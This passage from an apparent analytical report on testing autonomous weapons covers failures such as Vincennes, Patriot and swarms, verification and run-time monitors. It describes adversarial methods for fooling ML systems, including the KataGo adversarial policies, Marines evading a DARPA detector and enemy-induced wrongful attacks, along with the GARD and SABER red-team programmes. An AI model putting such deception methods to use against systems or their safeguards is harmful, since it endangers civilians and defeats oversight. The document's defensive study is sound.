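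The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded an airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one of them had associated it with a military code. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread their data.

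The design of the Aegis display still contributed to the error. It showed altitude as a number on a small screen, so a sailor had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing, which is easy in a quiet laboratory but much harder during a gun battle. Aegis would have passed an equipment test because its data were correct. To find the weakness, testers would have needed a tired crew, a simultaneous fight with boats, and an airliner running late. A simulator can reproduce most of these conditions, but not the crew's fear of being sunk.

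In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew accepted the system's wrong classification, while the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data. In his review, Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in Patriot's human-factors documents, although specialists had discussed the case widely.

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The carrier group had made its first attack on the Houthis in Yemen hours before. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Houthis retaliated earlier than the crew expected, which put more stress on people and equipment.

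### Swarms and first encounters

Some failures appear only when several systems interact. Engineers call a whole system's behaviour emergent when it is hard to predict from the parts. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a satellite telephone call, where the delay makes two polite people keep talking and pausing at the same time. Testing the telephones or the speakers alone would reveal no fault.

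A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Suppose each drone is a munition that attacks if its confidence that it has found a launcher is at least 0.9, or at least 0.7 when a neighbour reports a possible launcher in the same place. Two of these munitions each mistake a water tanker for a possible launcher, with a confidence of 0.75. The first reports it, and the second treats the report as confirmation and attacks. Neither would have attacked alone, so a thousand solo test flights past the tanker would have produced no attack.

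Proportionality assessments can fail in a similar way. Ten munitions might each calculate an acceptably small risk to the same clinic, while no part of the swarm adds up the total.

Opposing systems may never meet before a battle. One side's patrol boat might approach unknown vessels to identify them, while the other side's boat might treat any approaching vessel as an attacker. Both boats could pass all of their own navies' tests and still start shooting within seconds of meeting. Neither government can test them together without revealing its software to the other.

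### The flash crash

The stock market provides an unusually well-documented civilian example. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and CFTC, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

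High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought some of the contracts and began rapidly trading them among themselves. That raised trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period these traders accounted for about half of all trading in the contract but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold.

A simple model shows why such a program could behave well in a calm market. Let B be ordinary trading per minute, and let each contract the program sells generate m contracts of trading in the next minute. The volume V then follows

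V(next minute) = B + 0.09 × m × V(this minute).

If m is 5, the volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If m is above about 11, 0.09 × m exceeds 1 and the volume grows every minute. A test in a calm market wouldn't reveal this threshold. A replay of old market data wouldn't either, because recorded traders can't react to the program's orders. A weapons test that uses recordings of an enemy's past behaviour has the same limitation.

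People still dispute the causes of the 2010 flash crash. The futures exchange questioned how much a large automated selling program mattered, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, alleging that his fake orders had contributed. But investigators could reconstruct the events because exchanges keep time-stamped records of orders, and an automatic five-second halt in futures trading gave buyers time to return. Two opposing armies have no shared record of events, and no exchange can halt their machines.

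### Simulation and its validation

Simulation can supply the crowds of aircraft and the bad weather that a range lacks. Major General Robert McMurry, then head of the Air Force Research Laboratory, said testers of autonomous aircraft couldn't get the environment they needed in the real world and would have to rely heavily on modelling, according to Defense One's *The Air Force Doesn’t Know How to Test Its Future Robotic Wingmen*. He said this in 2016, but the difficulty remains.

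To validate a simulator, a team uses it to predict the results of real trials, runs the trials, and compares the two. The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and a few trials can test the predictions only roughly. If the simulator predicts that the munition will detect 90 per cent of launchers and the munition detects 18 out of 20, the figures match, but the trials are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. For an error that occurs once in 10,000 flights, the team may have no real cases to compare.

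A simulator can also omit something that nobody thought relevant. In February 2020, two Patriot missiles failed against a test target because of a software error, according to CSIS. DOT&E found that laboratory runs before the flight had missed the error because they updated the missile's software by a different process. DOT&E also judged Patriot's simulations still too weak to support numerical assessments of its effectiveness. A new weapon has much less real data to check its simulations against than Patriot, which had been in service for nearly four decades and through two wars.

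### Live trials with simulated forces

A mixed trial combines real crews and equipment in the field with people in simulators and forces that exist only in software. Engineers call this live, virtual and constructive simulation. The US Army already had it among its operational test tools when *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues, 2010) described a workshop for military testers at Fort Hood in Texas. The testers listed realistic field conditions and undesirable emergent behaviour among their difficulties.

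Mixed trials would suit much of the Patriot problem. A team could put thousands of simulated friendly aircraft on a real crew's screens, switch off some of their transponders, and cut the crew's link to headquarters. But software usually adds simulated aircraft to the radar's output. The radar receives no echo from them, so the interference that Hawley blames for the F/A-18 shootdown would be missing unless somebody modelled it. Testers still need to put real machines close together to see how they physically interact.

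Recent American trials of drone boats show the kinds of failure such tests can reveal. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat stalled during a Navy test off California and another, from a rival manufacturer, ran into it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. According to Reuters, the causes included human error and failures of communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

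Both accidents involved several systems at once, and a trial of one boat on an empty sea could not have produced the collision. It was much better to find these faults off California than in battle, but the boats weren't under fire or being jammed. The trials found faults in fairly easy conditions, which suggests that testers hadn't yet tried harder ones.

### Testing in Ukraine

War itself provides the most realistic conditions. In July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, invited foreign companies to send weapons for Ukrainian troops to try at the front and report on. Ukraine also has a large amount of data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one system, OCHI, had collected two million hours of drone video since 2022.

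Some of this knowledge goes out of date within weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, was about 70 per cent effective when it was first used in Ukraine but 6 per cent effective six weeks later, after Russian forces adapted their jamming. At ten flights a day, a test team would complete 420 flights in six weeks. Even if the team finished them all without a wrongful attack, the results would support only a claim that the rate is below about one wrongful attack in 140 flights, and by then the jamming might have changed. Pictures of vehicles and terrain should stay useful for longer, so testers need to date each kind of evidence separately.

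Battlefield data is also often missing where it is most needed. A drone that loses its video link sends back no picture of what it hit, and that may be when its software is most likely to fail. Troops can often see whether they destroyed a tank, but they may have no way to check who was in a house behind enemy lines. Combat therefore provides more evidence about effectiveness than about compliance. Recorders on the weapons would help when someone can recover them. Israeli recordings revealed the clock error behind the Patriot failure at Dhahran. American commanders had decided against using external recorders because they feared the recorders would shut Patriot down.

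A battlefield trial mostly endangers people who did not design the weapon. Ukrainian soldiers may reasonably accept an unproven drone if the alternative is to fight without one. Civilians near its targets have no such choice, and an unlawful attack on them is still unlawful even if the manufacturer learns from it. Testing on a range first, with mixed trials for the crew and the command post, at least removes the faults that an army can find without putting those civilians at risk.

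## An opponent who looks for the failure

Random test missions show how often the munition makes a wrongful attack when nobody is deliberately creating the situations it meets. In war, an enemy creates many of them. Let f(s) be the chance of a wrongful attack in situation s, and q(s) the share of flights that meet that situation. The average-case risk per flight, which the three-over-n rule bounds, is the sum of q(s) × f(s) over all situations. The worst-case risk is the largest value of f(s) among the situations the enemy can create.

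Average-case and worst-case risk can differ greatly. Suppose the munition can meet a thousand situations, all equally likely, and always makes a wrongful attack in one of them but never in the others. Its average-case risk is 0.1 per cent, but its worst-case risk is 100 per cent if the enemy can create that one situation.

### Finding one failure in a thousand

Each random try at this munition has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the failure. The chance that 1,000 tries all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so 1,000 tries have a 63 per cent chance of finding it.

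A searcher who learns from each try needs far fewer tries than one who doesn't. Suppose a situation has ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the lorry has a canopy or the sun is low, and only one of the 1,024 combinations causes a wrongful attack. Suppose also that the munition comes a little closer before turning away for each feature that matches that combination. The searcher can start anywhere, change one feature at a time, and keep each change that brings the munition closer. This finds the failure in at most 11 tries. Real software gives less tidy hints, and some failures give none until the searcher hits them exactly, so a real search may take more.

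The enemy can then use the discovery again and again, because a weakness in the recognition software is present in every copy, unlike a worn fuze, which affects only one munition. If the situation that causes the failure came up only by chance, an army that launched 10,000 of these munitions would expect ten wrongful attacks. If the enemy set it up on one flight in five, the army would expect about 2,000.

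### Making it miss and making it break the law

Deception is more familiar as a way to make weapons miss. An enemy hides launchers under nets or sets out decoys to draw fire. But an enemy may also want a munition to kill civilians, because footage of the deaths can turn allies and voters against the army that fired it. An attack that the enemy provokes in this way is an induced violation. The enemy might make a protected object look like a target, or mix real targets so closely with civilians that the munition misidentifies them.

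Disguising launchers as civilian lorries can serve both aims. In the earlier example, a classifier found 19 of 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles and wrongly flagged 49 others. If disguises cut the number of launchers it finds to 10, the army might respond by lowering the confidence score needed for an attack. The classifier may then find 19 again, but if it wrongly flags 15 per cent of the other 980 vehicles instead of 5 per cent, the number of false alarms rises from 49 to 147, which triples the danger to civilians.

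Camouflage and decoys are lawful ruses, but Additional Protocol I forbids fighters to pose as civilians in order to kill or capture an opponent, and forbids using civilians as shields. Under the Protocol, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties towards civilians, so an army can't excuse a strike on a bus merely by showing that the enemy broke the law. An honest and reasonable mistake is usually a better defence, but it is weaker if the army's own testers had already found that the trick works and the commander launched the munition anyway.

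### KataGo

The best evidence on guided search comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program first published in 2019, learned mostly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Before each move it looks ahead at possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

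Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against a copy of KataGo that did not learn, and trained only on its own moves. The team could give KataGo's network any position and see its response, but did not use the network's internal numbers. They started the attacker against weak early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

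The attacker first succeeded by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games this way against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule to stop KataGo passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of the next games.

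So the team ran the search again. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. It won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour per move on good home equipment. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

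The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the rings. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture. A rule that the munition may attack only when its confidence is high would not protect against this kind of weakness.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before the search exposed it. An expert player on the team then studied the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

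### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training. By May 2023 the old attacker lost all 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

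Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own continuing programme of training on known attacks. Another was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new trick and KataGo then learned to resist it. For the last, the team built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different design of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. Each time, an attacker trained against the defended program won a large share of games:

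| Go program | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on known attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more known attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring trick. The differences are slight to a human player, who could easily tell a novice how to avoid them all. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

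The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Training KataGo to resist any one known attack also took relatively little computing; over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, but nobody appears to have published a KataGo that withstands newly trained attackers.

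Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In other ways Go favours the defender, because the attacker can only make legal moves and KataGo is much stronger than any human. An enemy in war can change almost anything the munition's camera sees. The same pattern appears in at least one unrelated field. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut successful attacks on the main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new attacker then succeeded mostly through a different weak point. The retraining also reduced the software's ordinary accuracy from about 96 to 94.5 per cent.

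### The Marines and the cardboard box

People can run a guided search without a computer. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a trial of a system for detecting people, which came from Squad X, a DARPA programme to make small units more aware of their surroundings. According to Business Insider, engineers had spent six days improving the system with a team of US Marines. They then put it in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to reach and touch it undetected.

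HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* describes how Marines got past a robot's detector. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree. The detector missed them because it had learned to recognise people walking, and movements such as somersaults don't look much like walking.

This is a second-hand story about a prototype, and current detectors learn from many more pictures. Still, *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) reports that the Marines needed only a day to find tricks that worked. They had just spent a week with the system, so they had a good idea of what it was trained to detect.

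The Marines made the detector miss. In a sentry that is a failure of effectiveness, but in the launcher-hunting munition the same weakness could be a failure of compliance. If the munition counts bystanders before it dives, and its software recognises only people who are walking, it may miss a family sheltering under a tarpaulin beside the road.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on deliberate attacks against machine learning. It created the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), because existing defences protected only against attacks their designers had defined in advance. The announcement, DARPA (2019), gives the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car reads it as a 45 mph speed limit and accelerates through the junction. This is closer to an induced violation than to a miss, because the deception makes the machine do harm.

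GARD's main public products are tools, including Armory, a test bed in which researchers can run a defence against known attacks and then vary the scenario to see whether the defence still works, as DARPA (2021) describes. In DefenseScoop (2024), DARPA official Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The programme was due to wind down that year. A state-of-the-art defence is better than the others, but KataGo gives reason to doubt that this is enough.

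GARD left much unresolved. DARPA's *SABER*, the summary of the second programme, describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated attacks on it in operational settings. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a two-year effort to build an exemplary red team, a group that plays the enemy. The team is to attack a self-driving ground vehicle in the first series of exercises and a drone in the second. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had focused too much on the AI model itself, when an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

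The design has several strengths. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with different levels of knowledge about its target, from full access down to almost none, so the results should indicate how much a real enemy would need to know. The programme also counts the red team's time and costs. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives the red team's score as

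R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C).

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, put on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. If the weights are equal and P, T and C are all 0.5, R is 2. If the red team then halves its time without reducing the vehicle's performance further, R rises to 2.4. This 20 per cent gain equals the programme's target for the third of the four experiments in each series. A higher score doesn't always mean a more damaging attack, so a tester would want to see P, T and C separately.

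For compliance, the larger problem is what P measures. The main measure is average speed for the ground vehicle, and how often it completes a reconnaissance or strike mission for the drone. Both concern whether an opponent can make the machine miss its objective. A drone that hit a bus would get the same score as one that flew home without firing, because both would have failed their missions.

The ground vehicle may also have to find targets. A question in the FAQ gives the source of the vehicle under test as RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that four RACER vehicles drove, searched and detected simulated targets autonomously in a demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky, while a person approved each shot. A trial that measured only speed would not show whether an enemy could make such vehicles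 present the wrong target for approval.

SABER appears to have published no results as of October 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates a contract with BAE Systems for about $3.9 million to 1 February 2026. If the two years began then, the ground exercises should now be under way and the drone exercises should begin in 2027. The programme is classified Secret, so outsiders may never see most of its findings.

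REBAR, the DARPA-funded benchmark for simulated drones, records whether a drone marks targets with civilians nearby, but in situations that its designers varied step by step, with no opponent looking for the worst one. A test for induced violations would need both this kind of record and an opponent. A red team would try to make the munition attack dummy buses and ambulances, and testers would record how often it succeeded and how much time and knowledge it needed. Such a test may exist in secret, but the public measures of these programmes don't include one.

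### Red teams

A red team is the most direct answer to an enemy who looks for failures, because it can look for them first. The Pentagon has an established series of cyber-security tests that ends with testers playing a hostile hacker. Bastian told prospective contractors in March 2025 that nothing equivalent existed for AI, and that the department had no proper test grounds, techniques or guidelines for it.

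A red team that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose engineers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the munition has a serious weakness, and the red team would find such a weakness 80 per cent of the time. If the red team finds none, the chance that one exists is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. If it would find such a weakness only 20 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 44 per cent. Testers rarely know how likely the red team is to find a weakness. They could plant some and count how many it finds, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

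The KataGo results also suggest that the final test needs a red team whose earlier attacks the developers have not used for training. After nine rounds of training against attackers, KataGo could beat all the earlier ones, and someone who tested it only against those would have thought it nearly secure. Automated tools can make new attacks easier to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations that a program handles badly and does not have to train a whole new opponent to find them.

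### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training means adding successful attacks to the training data so that the software learns to resist them. Its record outside Go is similar. *Position* (2025) describes a long cycle in image recognition in which researchers proposed a defence, others broke it, and a new defence followed. An attacker needs only one route that the defender has not covered. Adversarial training is still worth doing because it blocks known attacks and makes new ones harder to find, but testers can't treat resistance to old attacks as evidence that the software will resist new ones.

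Certified robustness uses a mathematical method to guarantee that, for a given picture, no change below a certain size, such as a slight change in the brightness of every pixel, will alter the software's answer. The guarantee covers every possible attack within that limit, including those nobody has thought of, which no amount of red-teaming can do.

A net over a lorry or a cardboard box over a Marine changes far more of the picture than a typical certificate allows. A certificate also guarantees only that the software's answer stays the same, so if the software mistakes a water tanker for a launcher to begin with, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer. *Position* accordingly argues that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure. For many tactics, there is no obvious way to measure the size of a change. Tseng and colleagues faced this problem in Go and had to define robustness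 by how much computing an attacker needed and whether a human would make the same blunder.

### Frequent updates

An army can also try to change its software faster than the enemy can learn its weaknesses. Suppose the enemy needs D days after each update to find a weakness, and the army then needs U days to notice the problem, fix it and send the new software to the troops. The munition is exposed for U / (D + U) of the time. If D is 30 and U is 10, that is 25 per cent.

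At ten flights a day, the 3,000 clean flights needed to limit the rate of wrongful attacks to one in 1,000 flights would raise U to 300 days, and the munition would be exposed 91 per cent of the time. The army could settle for 150 flights, which would take 15 days and reduce the exposure to a third of the time if the repair itself takes no time. But 150 clean flights rule out only faults that cause a wrongful attack on at least one flight in 50. Shortening the tests therefore reduces the risk from the enemy but increases the risk of using software with undetected faults.

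The army must also notice the weakness. An enemy who has found a way to hide launchers will keep it secret. An enemy who provokes attacks on civilians for publicity will release the footage, so the army should learn of that trick sooner, though only after people have died.

Giving each batch of munitions different software would limit the damage if an enemy found a flaw in one version. However, each version would need its own tests, and versions built in similar ways may share weaknesses. The program trained to attack KataGo won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs, but human players who understood the ring trick could use it to beat both.

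### Limits on real enemies

Those low win rates also support the important objection that real enemies don't have a laboratory's advantages. The attackers of KataGo could play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers in most demonstrations of attacks on AI had complete control of the data and access to the system's inner workings, so the results may not carry over to military operations. An enemy under the munition's flight path may see it only for seconds, and could lose a launcher and its crew in each failed experiment.

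The objection is strongest in the first weeks of a war. After that, the enemy gets more information without having to experiment. It can study the ten or so wrongful attacks that happen by chance in a campaign of 10,000 flights, and may notice what they have in common. It may also recover an unexploded munition with its software intact, and its engineers could then probe a copy as freely as Wang and colleagues probed KataGo. Russian forces took about six weeks to make the Excalibur shell largely ineffective in Ukraine by jamming its satellite signal, although jamming is better understood than deceiving a classifier.

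Testers should state what knowledge and resources they assume the enemy has. The Pentagon's directive calls for tests against "realistic and practicable countermeasures" but doesn't define them. A test team could define them as whatever a red team can achieve in, say, six weeks with one captured munition. The commander would then know what the result covers and when it might no longer hold.

Armies have long fooled human soldiers with dummy tanks and false radio traffic, so a weapon that an enemy can sometimes fool is not necessarily worse than the crew it replaces. A fair comparison would test both against the same disguises. If trained drone crews attacked 8 of 20 disguised buses and the munition attacked 10 of 20, the difference could easily be due to chance because there were so few trials.

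The crews and the munition might perform differently on the second day. An officer can tell the crews in one sentence what to look for, and they may then attack only two. The munition will probably attack about ten again, and will keep doing so until engineers retrain it and somebody retests it. The engineers can then load the correction into every munition at once, while new crews will have to learn the lesson for themselves.

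## Mathematical proof and limits enforced during use

Trials and red teams examine some of the situations a weapon may meet, and testers have to infer how it will behave in the rest. A formal proof can cover every situation. Engineers state a property of a program in mathematical language and then prove that no input can make the program violate it. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weapon that cannot fire while its turret is rotating.

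Suppose the launcher-hunting munition must not strike anything more than two hours after launch. Its program contains a single instruction that starts a dive, and carries it out only if

t + d ≤ 120,

where t is the time since launch in minutes and d is the longest a dive can last. Every dive therefore ends by the 120th minute, whatever the camera records on the way. By comparison, 3,000 clean flights would only limit the rate of late strikes to about one in 1,000 flights.

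The argument holds only if the clock is right. Rounding made the clock in the Patriot battery at Dhahran wrong by a third of a second after 100 hours. A proof that treated time as an exact number would have missed that error. To catch it, the proof would have needed to model the computer's 24-bit arithmetic and include a requirement that the clock still be accurate after 100 hours.

### Parnas on proofs

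In one of his eight 1985 essays, Parnas considered whether proofs could make Reagan's missile shield reliable. The programs whose proofs he had seen were all well under 500 lines long and performed neat mathematical tasks, while forecasts for the shield's software ran to 10 million instructions.

He also pointed out that nobody had a specification to prove the software against. Even if somebody wrote one, it might be wrong or incomplete, and proving that a program satisfied it would not show that the program would do what people expected. Enemy action would destroy some of the computers, but in 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions. He doubted long proofs in general, because even mathematicians publish faulty ones, and nobody except the author was likely to read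 a proof about missile software.

Proof checkers have largely resolved the last objection. A proof checker is a fairly small program that checks each step of a proof and rejects any that breaks the rules of logic, so people can trust a long proof without reading it.

The objection about size is weaker too. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what each program may use. The work took some 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years, including the tools. At the same rate, 10 million lines of code would take about 23,000 person-years.

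Hardware damage remains difficult to account for in proofs. The seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked correctly. In 2015 a Microsoft team proved for a system called IronFleet that a group of computers sharing a task would stay consistent if some of them crashed. But the proof assumed that a failed computer stops rather than sending false messages. An enemy who takes control of one computer can make it send any message.

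### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, put the seL4 kernel and other verified software into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team started with control of one compartment of the onboard computer and had six weeks to reach the rest. The team could crash the software in that compartment but couldn't break out and disturb the flight controls. Engineers later staged an attack in flight, with the same result.

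Only parts of the helicopter's software had proofs. The kernel kept the compartments apart, so a fault or an intruder in an unproven part could not reach the others. The trial tested this isolation, so a helicopter whose camera software mistook buses for launchers would have passed. Isolation could still help with compliance. Engineers could put the munition's timer and boundary check in a separate compartment, where a hacker who had taken over the recognition software couldn't alter them.

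The Department of Defense refers testers to HACMS in its guidebook on autonomous systems, but warns that formal verification needs expensive specialists, takes a lot of computing for very large systems, and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. Haugh and colleagues add that any change to a system risks invalidating its proofs. This is a problem for an army that wants to reprogram its weapons every few weeks.

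### Proofs about neural networks

Learned software has no readable logic, but it is still arithmetic, so engineers can prove things about it. In a common kind of neural network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum z if it is positive and zero if it is not, which we can write as r(z) = max(0, z). Take a tiny network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and the output

y = r(x) − r(x − 0.5).

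Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is never negative. A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. Because this range includes negative values, the verifier then splits the problem at the point where the second unit switches on. When x is 0.5 or less, the second term is zero and y = x. When x is more than 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Since y isn't negative in either case, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

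Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers therefore depend on shortcuts that rule out most cases in groups.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used such a method, Reluplex, on networks of 300 units from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and recommends a turn or no turn. The team proved, for example, that certain networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. They also found a case in which one network violated a required property.

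These proofs covered single recommendations. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran followed the recommendations through whole encounters and found collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors and another aircraft that flew straight. A network can therefore satisfy several sensible properties and still fail to prevent collisions.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. α,β-CROWN, which uses graphics processors to examine many cases at once, won the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But for networks of that kind, the proofs typically establish only certified robustness, meaning that tiny changes to a particular picture won't change how the network classifies it. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that a network can violate a property that a verifier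 has "proved" if the verifier ignores rounding.

ACAS Xu is much easier to verify than the munition. Its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write "close ahead and approaching" as a few inequalities. The munition's input is an image of perhaps a million pixels, and nobody can write down which possible images show a bus.

### Proofs written with AI

AI may soon make proofs much easier to write. In 2025 a benchmark called Verina tested whether AI models could write small programs, specifications for them, and proofs that the programs met the specifications. The best model got fewer than 5 per cent of the proofs right at the first attempt. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, reported that a colleague had used an AI model to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives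 back the original. A proof checker can confirm such a proof, so no one has to trust the AI that wrote it.

If this progress continues, the estimate of 23,000 person-years will soon be far too high. But the best model in Verina got only about half of the specifications right, and a proof checker can't detect when a specification states the wrong requirement. Compression is also unusually easy to specify, because everyone agrees that the decompressed file should match the original.

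Nobody has a comparable specification for choosing targets. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as a person who does not belong to any of several categories of fighter. A person's status therefore depends on membership, and protection from attack also depends on conduct. Engineers can't express membership or conduct as a formula about pixels.

They can prove weaker statements, such as "if the recognition software reports a person within 50 metres of the target, the munition does not dive". Similarly, in 2016 Louise Dennis and colleagues could prove that a program choosing emergency actions for an uncrewed aircraft would pick the least bad plan available, given its information about the situation and a ranking of bad outcomes. But if the munition's recognition software fails to report a family under a tarpaulin, the munition will dive even though the proof is valid.

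### A monitor, step by step

Proof works best for a small program that enforces a measurable rule. Engineers can therefore leave the complex software unproven and add a run-time monitor that overrides it near a set limit. The Department of Defense calls this a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy. Some F-16s already have one that rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a collision with the ground.

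In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a newer monitor that they fitted to the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test control software.

1. Engineers turn each limit into a number that is positive while the aircraft is within it. For an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, this could be the aircraft's height above the floor. If there are several limits, the monitor uses the smallest number.
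2. Engineers choose a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees.
3. During the flight, the monitor uses a simplified model of the aircraft to predict the path it would follow if it began the backup manoeuvre now.
4. The monitor finds the smallest safety number along that path and checks that the aircraft would complete the turn.
5. As this margin shrinks, the monitor mixes more of the backup command into the pilot's command. The share λ runs from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the monitor does.

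If h is the safety number, the backup manoeuvre takes T seconds, and h_b is a second number that becomes positive once the turn is complete, then

margin = min(smallest h over the next T seconds, h_b after T seconds).

The monitor thus checks whether the aircraft can still stay inside its limits, which is a stricter test than whether it is inside them now. An aircraft 50 metres from a boundary and heading straight for it is still inside, but may be unable to avoid crossing it.

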